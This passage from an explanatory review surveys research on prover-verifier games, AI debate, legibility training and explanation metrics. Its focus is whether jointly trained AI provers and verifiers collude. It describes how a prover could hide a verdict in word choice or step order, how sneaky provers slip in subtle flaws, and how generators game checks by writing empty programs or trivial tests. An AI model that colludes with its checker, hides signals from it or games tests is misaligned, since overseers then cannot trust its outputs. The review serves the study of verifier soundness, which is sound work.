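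The scores for FindThePlus are also a best case. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues report the version that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four runs. The reported scores come from the same test they used to choose that version. They acknowledge that the verifier may also accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

### When no perfect verifier exists

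The verifier-first guarantee assumes that some verifier can be right on every input. Hammond and Adam-Day show that it fails without this assumption. Their published example has a mistake, since the prover has a better reply than the one in the claimed equilibrium, but the conclusion is correct and a simpler example supports it. Suppose that there are four kinds of input and the verifier can mix three fixed rules:

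| Kind of input | Share of inputs | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common, answer yes | 45% | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Common, answer yes | 45% | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Rare, answer yes | 5% | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Rare, answer no | 5% | Accept | Reject | Reject |

A verifier that tosses a coin between B and C accepts every yes input at least half the time and never accepts the no input. This is a valid proof system because the completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. But the average loss is lowest when the verifier uses rule A 80 per cent of the time. The verifier then does well on the common inputs, but it accepts the rare false claim with a probability of 0.8 and the rare true one with a probability of only 0.2.

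Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the average with the worst case. Let ε_c be the verifier's highest error on any yes input and ε_s its highest error on any no input. The verifier minimises

ε_c + ε_s,

and the prover minimises ε_c − ε_s. They prove that the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate verifier-first equilibria of this game. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) asks the same question of earlier guarantees: whether they limit false acceptance for every prover strategy or only an average error over tasks.

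Measuring the worst-case error also reveals the fish and fruit code, because Merlin and Arthur always fail on the two crowded pictures. Both worst-case errors are therefore 1, however many kinds of fruit and fish there are.

A single mislabelled or unrecognisable photograph can push the worst-case error to 1 whatever the verifier does. The loss also has to cover inputs outside the training data. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst, but someone would have to supply the correct answers for those inputs. They didn't use this adversary in their experiments.

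### More rounds, more provers and zero knowledge

In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover sends one message. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In complexity theory, this interaction expands the class of provable problems from NP to the much larger PSPACE.

Another setup has two provers with the same goal. They can agree on a strategy and share random numbers beforehand, but can't communicate once the questions start, so the verifier can check their answers against each other. This further extends the class of problems the verifier can decide, to NEXP.

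Neither change prevents the prover and verifier from using a code. In the first experiment, each message names one of about ten nodes in a network, so even a single message can encode a yes-or-no label, and every further round or prover adds capacity. The verifier does gain the chance to ask something the prover couldn't prepare for, but this helps only if the verifier checks the answer. A pair with a shared loss could learn to ignore the question and signal the label as before.

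Two provers with the same goal are a weak safeguard against collusion. The theory allows them to agree on a code in advance, and the soundness condition makes such a code useless. Training the provers together is one way for them to agree. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) also notes that a verifier can't check whether two provers are independent, so practical uses always require some trust. Two copies of one language model may well give matching answers without communicating. A second prover with the opposite goal, such as Morgana, has a direct reason to break a code.

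Hammond and Adam-Day's last variant aims for zero knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns only whether the claim is true. It adds a second verifier, which tries to extract extra information from the prover, and a simulator, which tries to imitate their conversation given only the input and the answer. The prover's loss rises when the simulator fails.

The zero-knowledge penalty does not prevent collusion, because a bare code is already zero-knowledge. If the prover sends "yes" for true claims and "no" for false ones, the simulator can reproduce the message perfectly. A code therefore incurs less penalty than informative evidence, and soundness has to rule it out. Hammond and Adam-Day recognise a similar danger, that a prover could satisfy the penalty by always sending the same message. In their proof, the prover puts the validity of the proof system first and reduces the leak only among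 strategies that do equally well on validity.

### Networks and buggy programs

In the first of two tasks used to test the protocols, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks were the same apart from the order of their nodes. It was too weak to do this reliably alone. With one prover and several rounds of messages, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, but the single-message game, debate and the two-prover version brought no improvement.

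Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task. The verifier can pick a random node in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. This strategy is impossible if the verifier can't send messages, and it is harder to learn with several provers. The result is therefore weak evidence about the protocols in general.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its description. The dataset contained 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. The researchers trained both models over eight rounds by fine-tuning them on conversations in which they had succeeded.

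Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The multi-round versions with one and with two provers improved accuracy the most, by around 11 per cent. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts. In debate, the verifier rejected too many programs, possibly because one debater only had to point out a single bug while the other had to defend every line.

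We can't tell from these experiments whether extra provers or rounds reduce collusion. Hammond and Adam-Day scored each verifier with the provers it had trained with, and they report no test of a frozen verifier with a newly trained prover. Their "worst case" measure is based on the hardest programs, not the most deceptive prover, so a verifier that had learned to rely on a giveaway in its provers' messages would still score well.

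One of their improvements makes this gap more important. To stop the verifier from rejecting nearly everything, they replaced its guess with the true label in 80 per cent of training conversations at first, falling to zero. This made every protocol better on the hardest programs, but it also trains the verifier to predict the label from anything in the conversation that correlates with it, including a tell. The verifier sees the whole program, so it has something to check the prover's claims against, but the published scores can't show how much of its accuracy comes from checking and how much from reading a tell.

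### A judge that never adapts

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) avoided this problem in *AI safety via debate* by fixing the verifier before the provers moved. In their experiment, two debaters, one honest and one lying, see a handwritten digit from MNIST. They take turns revealing pixels, and a judge that sees only those pixels decides which debater is right.

The judge was a small network trained to classify digits from either four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It received each pixel's position and value. Unlike the evaluators trained on random subsets for one-pixel certificates, it was trained on exactly the number of pixels it would later receive.

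The debaters were played by a search program rather than trained networks. For every move, it tried 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge. In one game that OpenAI shows, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6, but the judge still decides on 5 after six pixels.

The table gives the percentage of test images on which the judge was right:

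| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the claim | Debate, liar declares a digit first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The middle column is the closer comparison with random pixels, because the judge has to pick from all ten digits in both. In the last column, which Irving and colleagues emphasise, the judge only compares the two declared digits. The honest debater still had a hard task there, because the liar won the image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

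The debaters can't have developed a code with this judge, because it never learned from their choices. The rules also limit what a position can signal. L2X could send a black background pixel, but a debater may reveal only lit ones, so each position shows where there is ink. The honest debater can still pick the pixels that most strongly suggest the right digit, but the liar can do the same for the false digit. This makes the win rate more informative than the judge's accuracy would be with a single helpful prover.

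In Anil and colleagues' terms, the judge moves first, but it isn't at a Stackelberg equilibrium because its training didn't account for how a liar would respond. A liar could especially easily convince it that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the honest debater couldn't reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have ink. A judge trained against liars might have learned to give such claims less weight, as the verifier in FindThePlus learned to reject a convincing patch.

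Irving and colleagues decided against training the judge with the debaters because joint training requires knowing the correct answer during the game, and they want debate to work on questions where nobody knows it. They did not make this choice to prevent collusion.

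## Training language models to write checkable solutions

School mathematics problems come with answers, so researchers can use them to train a judge together with a prover whose certificate is a written solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with models from the GPT-4 family. Their goal was legibility, meaning reasoning that is clear and easy to check. A model's solutions are legible to people if people accept the correct ones and reject incorrect ones that look similar.

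Training a model only for accuracy can make its solutions harder to understand. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model with a reward only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors.

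A program compared only the final answer with the known one. No verifier took part, so the unreadable text was not a code. But the check did not constrain the wording, and a prover colluding with a verifier could use the wording as a code.

### Room for a code in a written solution

A prover can support the same answer with many different texts. Suppose a solution has ten places where "so" and "therefore" would do equally well. The prover can then write 1,024 versions with the same steps, and its choice among them can carry ten bits. The verifier needs only one bit to decide whether the answer is correct. The order of the steps or the layout could also carry that bit.

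A cooperative prover and verifier could develop such a code through the same feedback loop that made the sea patch stand for boats. The loop could start with a prover that tends to write "therefore" when it is confident, and whose confident answers are usually right. If the prover also loses reward when the verifier accepts a wrong solution, it learns to use the word only for answers it is confident in.

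### One prover with two prompts

Kirchner and colleagues added an adversarial prover, which they call "sneaky". The sneaky and helpful provers are the same network with different instructions. The verifier is a much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. It represents a person who has to check the work of a more capable system.

They enlarged a set of school problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and gave half the problems to the prover and half to the verifier. Each round of training then goes as follows:

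1. Start again from the original verifier and train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the untrained prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. Start again from the original prover and train it by reinforcement learning against the new verifier. Half the time its instructions ask for a correct, well-explained solution. The other half, they also ask it to slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
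3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Only the collection of solutions passes from one round to the next. A code between the prover and verifier would therefore have to survive in those solutions, and the next prover would have to rediscover it from the verifier's scores.

For the theory, write v for the verifier's score, and let q be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful role, incorrect for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise. The reward r(v, q) has to meet two conditions:

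- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any two scores, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that under these conditions, if the provers can write any possible solution, the verifier-first equilibria are exactly the cases of perfect completeness and soundness.

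The reward that worked best in practice can favor a solution that doesn't fit the prover's role over one that does. It compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. A solution at or below the average receives −1. A solution above the average gains the difference if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. A correct solution from the helpful prover that scores just below average therefore receives −1, while an incorrect one that scores 0.5 above average receives −0.5. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way to give the prover a stronger incentive to be convincing.

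They also tried a reward closer to the theory, in which solutions that fit the role receive the verifier's score and all others receive −2. Training went less well with this reward, probably because it made the two roles too easy to tell apart.

### Accuracy and robustness

The game preserved legibility but produced lower accuracy than training on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 paper by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, reports 60 per cent accuracy with the game and 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness. According to OpenAI, the game produced half the improvement of correctness training alone. These are 2024 results on easy problems, and the gap may differ for newer models.

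To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues used a kind of test that Anil and colleagues had proposed. They froze the verifier from each of five rounds and trained new sneaky provers against it, with no weights shared with the helpful prover. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, after the first round none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until about the last round. The smaller verifier's improvement is partly a result of selection, because Kirchner and colleagues had tuned the mix of old and new solutions by checking whether its robustness rose from round to round.

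The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to see. In one example from late in training, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from the wrong number.

### Copying the mark

If the word "therefore" signals a correct solution, the sneaky prover can add it to incorrect ones, just as the rival prover in the class-wise game could send commas from the other class. Once the word is equally common in both kinds of solution, the next verifier can't use it to tell them apart. Sound arithmetic is harder to copy, because a solution with a wrong final answer must contain a mistake.

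This argument assumes the sneaky prover can write anything the helpful one can. Having the two provers share a network helps, since the helpful prover then can't keep a password in weights of its own. More elaborate codes also fail, because if the helpful prover spelled out its answer in the initial letters of its sentences, the sneaky prover could spell out its wrong answer the same way. A code could still work if it were easy to write for correct answers and very hard to write for wrong ones, like the subset-sum code that defeats Morgana, but nobody has shown that such a code arises in written solutions.

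The sneaky prover also needs enough training to find the mark. Kirchner and colleagues have some evidence on how long this takes. Every 400 steps, they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They then measured the chance that it would rank a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance was close to 1 by the end of the first round, but it stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round.

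In the early rounds, a verifier could have judged many solutions correctly just by recognising whether the sneaky prover wrote them. Kirchner and colleagues point out this danger. Such a cue is closer to what Anil and colleagues call a tell than to an agreed code, because the sneaky prover has nothing to gain from being recognised. With the flat −2 reward, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that each role quickly settled into its own style, which taught the verifier little about correctness.

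They report no private code between the helpful prover and the verifier. The result from the last round is evidence against a simple code, since a word that appeared mainly in correct solutions would also have helped the classifier identify the helpful prover. But a very small classifier with a small training set could miss a pattern that the verifier can learn.

The copying argument also depends on the answer key, which defines the sneaky prover's task but covers only the final answer. A solution with the right answer and a nonsensical step still counts as correct. The game can therefore make a mark worthless without making the steps support the answer, particularly if the verifier can solve the problem itself and ignore the steps.

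Kirchner and colleagues did see poor legibility when the verifier was as large as the prover, although accuracy was high. They suggest another explanation, that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute caused problems too. In one example from that experiment, the prover was asked how old someone's father is. It wrote at length about "useful notations" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars.

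### Readers without the answer key

As a check from outside the training loop, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions from the helpful prover, the starting model and the model trained only for correctness. Each person saw roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The study produced 15,983 judgements. The analysis left out four people who did no better than chance.

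Over the rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, even though the helpful prover now solved many more problems.

The human readers couldn't have learned a code, because nobody told them which of their judgements were right. They also couldn't have done well by approving every solution that looked tidy, because half the solutions were wrong. I think their results are the best sign in the paper that the solutions contained real evidence. The solutions could still have contained a signal for the verifier as well, such as frequent use of "therefore", because a solution can have that and be clear to people.

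The study also left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. These made up about a third of the problems in each round, so the results provide little evidence about the easiest and hardest ones.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. The abstract states that people became less accurate at judging them as training went on, but this comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may simply have become tired or careless. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the flaw in an appendix.

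The same pilot included training without roles, in which the prover was rewarded with the verifier's score whether or not its answer was correct. The verifiers became more robust to that kind of attack, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. If that result holds up, a verifier can become harder to fool without the text becoming easier for people to check.

### A translator for a fixed solver

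Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by using separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer, while in its sneaky role it argues for a wrong one. The sneaky prompt includes the right answer so that the translator can avoid it. The verifier sees the problem and the translation, and predicts whether the answer is correct.

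This changes the completeness requirement. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be correct and to convince the verifier, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when the answer is correct, so the translator isn't responsible for the solver's mistakes.

They used Llama 2, a model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, as solver and translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion. These are the accuracies on 1,024 test problems:

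| Model | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0 |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. This is a modest achievement, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator only has to copy a number. The ordinary game is also at a disadvantage, because its prover has no separate reasoning to work from when it writes the proof. Kim and Lee suggest that this could be another main cause of the gap.

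We also can't tell from the accuracy whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no human study, but they print some samples. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total. The faithful translation from round 8 works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

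The wrong translation follows more directly from its steps than the right one does. To tell them apart, a verifier has to notice that the question asks for the total and do the addition itself, or else rely on an irrelevant difference, such as the sneaky version writing "126 books" and the faithful one "168". This pair of samples shows that a "faithful" translation can leave out a step needed to reach the right answer, though a single pair can't show whether the verifier uses such irrelevant differences.

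In the game as Kim and Lee define it, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for a convincing translation even when the solver is wrong. It therefore has no reason to collude with the verifier by reserving a mark for correct answers. The prover in Anil and colleagues' game is similar, since it always argues for "yes".

The reward they used is different. If a translation keeps the solver's answer and scores one unit above average with the verifier, the translator's reward is 1 when the solver was right and −1 when the solver was wrong. A below-average score gives −2 in either case. A translator that can spot the solver's mistakes therefore has an incentive to write differently when it finds one, and the verifier has an incentive to learn the difference. Kirchner and colleagues' best reward gives their helpful prover a similar incentive. In both games, the defence is that the sneaky role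 can copy whatever the verifier has learned to trust.

Kim and Lee don't report a code between prover and verifier. The sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. But this is weaker evidence than Kirchner and colleagues' attacks with newly trained provers, because it only compares rounds within the game.

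### Pairs trained without a sneaky prover

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a generator and a verifier together without a sneaky role. The generator receives a reward for a correct final answer and for each step that the verifier approves. The verifier receives a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key.

*RL Tango* reports no collusion, and its rewards make it unlikely that the generator and verifier would develop a code for marking correct solutions. The generator is rewarded when the verifier approves a step, whether or not the step is right, so it would learn to put any mark that won approval into all its solutions, and the verifier could not use that mark to identify the correct ones. The weight on the step rewards also fell during training, which limited what the generator could gain by exploiting the verifier.

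On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with annotated errors, the verifier had an average F1 of 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the model it started from. This is also some evidence that the verifier learned more than its own partner's habits, since those alone would have helped little on other models' solutions.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with a verifier that reads a proof, lists its flaws and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, training rewarded the verifier only for correct formatting and an accurate grade. It could therefore receive full reward for grading a bad proof correctly even if it invented the flaws it listed.

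To prevent this, they trained a meta-verifier to check whether the flaws the verifier reported exist and justify the grade, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its grades stayed the same. Some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, since the same model was used for both the reward and the evaluation.

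The proofs also convinced people outside the training loop. Mathematicians judged that the final system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results would be hard to explain if the proofs had merely exploited weaknesses in the verifier.

The danger of collusion is greater when one network plays both roles and is trained on the sum of their rewards. *V1* (2026) trains a single model to write programs and to compare pairs of them, and warns that in naive versions the generator and verifier "collude". If training includes pairs in which both programs are wrong, the model can write empty programs, recognise them as wrong and collect the verifier's reward. *V1* therefore trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. In this form of collusion, the generator makes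 its programs easy to judge by not trying to solve the problem, but it doesn't use a private code, since anyone can see that an empty program is wrong.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk when one model writes both a program and its tests. If the model can see the program, it can write trivial tests that the program is sure to pass. The paper calls this self-collusion and avoids it by using two models with opposing rewards. The coder is rewarded when its program passes tests, and the tester is rewarded when the program fails them. A reference solution supplies the correct result for each test, so the tester can't gain reward by writing tests with wrong answers.

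With the smallest models, the coder scored 56.95 per cent on average, against 55.88 for a single model in both roles. But the single model wrote its tests without seeing the program, to prevent self-collusion, so the comparison doesn't measure how often self-collusion happens or how much damage it does.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, also warn about rewards that favour tests almost any program can pass. A verifier that relies on such tests is unsound because it accepts incorrect programs, which is a different failure from reading a coded signal in the prover's evidence. Both papers tie the tester's reward to known correctness, so the tester earns more for tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

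### When no answer key exists

Nearly all these defences rely on someone knowing the right answer. Shao and colleagues relaxed this requirement in their last two rounds of training by replacing human experts with automatic labels. The system analysed each new proof many times and labelled it correct if meta-verification confirmed none of the flaws it found. Any kind of mistake that the verifier always overlooked would enter the training data as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, so this does not seem to have been a serious problem in their case.

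Such collusion was a problem in *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). One model wrote questions and answers from documents, and another learned to answer the questions by searching. The second model was graded against the first model's answers, and the first model's reward depended on how often the second agreed with them. After training, GPT-6 Astra checked the answers against the documents. Between the first and third rounds, the share of answers on which the two models agreed but were wrong rose from 0.4 to 6.1 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.3 to 8.8 per cent for one with 9 billion.

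Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating and say that it does not imply intentional coordination. The models reinforce each other's mistakes, and their rising agreement looks like progress. This differs from a code, which would help the second model reach the right answer.

Using a separate model to score the questions did not help if that model had learned from the same documents. In a test on saved questions, the shares were still 6.4 and 8.7 per cent. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with a scorer that had learned only from other documents, the shares fell to 3.0 and 3.7 per cent.

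Training without an answer key doesn't always have this result. *CoVerRL* (2026) uses the majority answer among many attempts as a provisional key and trains a generator and verifier on it. The share of wrong solutions the verifier rejected rose from about 22 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed at around 5 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the rewards were accurate.

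A sneaky prover is harder to add when the correct answers are unknown, because its reward depends on knowing which answers are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on subjects with known answers and hoping that legibility carries over to other subjects. They didn't test this, since all their problems came from school mathematics.

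## Free-text explanations scored by a second model

Language models can also explain their answers in prose. There is no answer key for these explanations, so researchers often give them to a second model and count an explanation as good if that model can then predict the first model's answer. The first model is the prover and the second is the verifier.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates label leakage with the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation lists three facts: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The sentence "The answer is True" explains nothing, but it would score higher because the verifier only has to copy the answer.

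As in written solutions, the wording or order of an explanation can carry a code. For example, a prover could put the fact about horses first when the answer is yes, and the fact about Chuck Norris first when it is no. Anyone can learn the answer from the meaning of "The answer is True", so that sentence is not a code, but the test rewards it as well as coded explanations.

### An explainer and a layperson

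Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat explanation as communication between an "explainer" and a "layperson". The explainer sees a text and a classifier's prediction, and sends a few words from the text to the layperson. The layperson, a simple linear model, tries to guess the prediction from those words. They measure the share of texts on which the guess matches the classifier's prediction.

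They first compared existing explanation methods, then trained an explainer and a layperson together. They warn that such a pair could succeed by learning a "trivial" protocol. They don't give an example, but the pair could use "the" for positive and "of" for negative. They took three precautions:

- The explainer may not send stopwords, which are common words such as "the".
- Training hides the classifier's prediction from the explainer most of the time. By the end, the explainer sees it with a probability of 20 per cent.
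- The explainer also has to predict the classifier's internal state, which should make it pay attention to how the classifier decides.

None of these precautions rules out a code. The explainer can still use colour words, and because it reads the whole text, it can often work out the prediction. The third precaution doesn't directly constrain which words the explainer sends.

Treviso and Martins then asked people to play the layperson on 200 film reviews and 200 sentence pairs. For the pairs, the task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The layperson saw all of the second sentence but only selected words from the first. These are the percentages of correct guesses of the classifier's prediction:

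| Source of the words | Reviews, people | Reviews, machine | Pairs, people | Pairs, machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words with most attention from the classifier | 89.25 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Explainer trained with the layperson | 96.75 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 93.5 |

Of all the methods, the jointly trained explainer worked best for the machine and worst for people on sentence pairs. A private code would have this effect, because the people, like the human judges of written solutions, had not trained with the prover. But the machine had also learned which mistakes the classifier tends to make. That knowledge can probably explain only part of the 35-point gap, because the machine's lead over people was at most about 20 points with the other methods. Treviso and Martins conclude only that the task needs more sophisticated explainers.

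On reviews, people did almost as well as the machine from an average of fewer than three words per review. The words clearly conveyed the sentiment but, like the ten-word selections from L2X, they may not be the ones the classifier relied on.

### Separating explanations that leak

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct the test for free-text explanations. Their verifier, which they call a simulator, predicts another model's answer from the question and the explanation. It might succeed because the question is easy or because the explanation gives away the answer, so they control for both:

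1. Check whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. Within each group, leaking and non-leaking, calculate how much the explanation raises the simulator's accuracy compared with seeing only the question.
3. Average the two gains, giving each group equal weight however many explanations it contains.

The result is the leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS. Suppose a model writes 100 explanations (the figures are invented):

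| Group | Explanations | Correct from question alone | Correct with explanation | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | +40 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

Overall accuracy rises by 30 points, from 60 to 90 per cent. LAS is 15, the average of 40 and −10.

The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3 per cent of answers using explanations from one model that wrote them after choosing its answers, and 90.1 per cent using human explanations. But that model's LAS was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations and 10.3 for the best model in the study.

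Good explanations normally leak. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85 per cent of the time on the commonsense questions and 97 per cent on sentence pairs, and they don't consider this a fault. But it makes the score fragile, because half of the score on sentence pairs depends on the 3 per cent of human explanations that don't leak.

A bigger weakness is that LAS still rewards leaking. In the example, the 40-point gain could come entirely from sentences like "The answer is True". Equal weighting limits that gain's contribution to the score but doesn't remove it.

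The check for leaking can also catch some codes, because the simulator trains on the explanations and can learn their patterns. The check would miss a code that depends on the question. For example, a prover could repeat the question's first word for yes and its last word for no. The explanation alone doesn't show whether the word came first or last in the question, so the explanation would count as non-leaking.

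This matters for another experiment by Hase and colleagues, in which they trained the explaining model and the simulator together. The reward for an explanation was

α · log p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) · log p(answer | explanation),

where α sets the balance between helping the simulator and not leaking. A code that depends on the question would score very well. They report no such code, and the training had only a modest effect. In one case, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.6 to 75.2 per cent. With the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

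Human raters don't reliably guard against leaking either. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone.

### Training the scorer to ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues try to remove the leak before scoring. RORA has three stages:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are the suspected leaks.
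2. A language model rewrites those words once for each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same. "The answer is True" thus also appears as "The answer is False", whichever is right.
3. A larger model learns to predict the answer from the question and all versions of the explanation. An extra penalty pushes it to rely only on what works equally well in every version.

The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct answer compared with a model that sees only the question. The rewriting has a similar effect to the rival prover that sends commas from the other class.

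Jiang and colleagues compared RORA with LAS and with Rationale Quality, which *REV* (2022) defines as the plain gain in accuracy with no adjustment for leaking. These are the results on yes-or-no questions like the one about Chuck Norris. The three scales differ, so only comparisons within a column make sense:

| Explanation | Rationale Quality | LAS | RORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | 0.115 |
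| The same facts plus the answer | 0.406 | Undefined | 0.119 |
| The question restated as a claim | 0.376 | 0.131 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | Undefined | 0.038 |

Only RORA scores the facts nearly the same with and without the answer and ranks both versions above the empty explanations. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation leaked, leaving no non-leaking group to average. When Jiang and colleagues skipped the stages that deal with leaks, the answer alone scored 0.673, close to the total uncertainty in an evenly balanced yes-or-no question (ln 2, or about 0.69).

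RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters. For individual explanations, its correlation with the ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for the score that *REV* proposes. However, the rating instructions favoured RORA, because the raters were asked how much new information an explanation adds beyond the question and answer.

Removing leaks works only if the small model can find them. For the yes-or-no questions, Jiang and colleagues used FastText, which largely ignores word order. It could find a code that uses "therefore" for yes, but probably not one that depends on word order, such as putting the horses first. The explanations in these tests also came from people and from models that had not been trained against RORA, so the results don't show how well RORA would work against a prover that had.

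### Describing a model's activations

In the tests so far, the verifier had to recover an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ask it to recover an activation, the list of thousands of numbers that a language model computes at one point in a text. One model, the verbaliser, describes the activation in English. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into numbers. If h is the activation and z the description, training minimises the average of

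‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

The two models share one loss, like the models that used the sea and sky code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. They now start by training both models on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far.

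The check for hidden codes was to paraphrase the descriptions, shuffle their bullet points and translate them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the models weren't relying much on exact wording or order. But many of the claims in the descriptions were false. For a text about Korean history, for instance, the description named a historical source that the text doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

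### Good reconstructions from false claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) explains why training doesn't correct such errors. If changing one king's name to another barely affects the reconstruction, the loss barely penalises the wrong name. The phrase "Korean dynasty" may be enough to get most of the numbers right.

Dingeto tested this on a publicly released verbaliser for the model Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its reconstructions scored 0.84. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This figure is a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. The score would have been much the same if 98 per cent of the claims had been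 false, but the result doesn't show that they were.

Dingeto found actual codes in small artificial settings, where the exact contents of each activation were known because the sentences came from templates. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false claims. In one case, the verbaliser filled in a detail that the model being explained had not yet processed. The detail couldn't describe the activation, so it must have carried other information.

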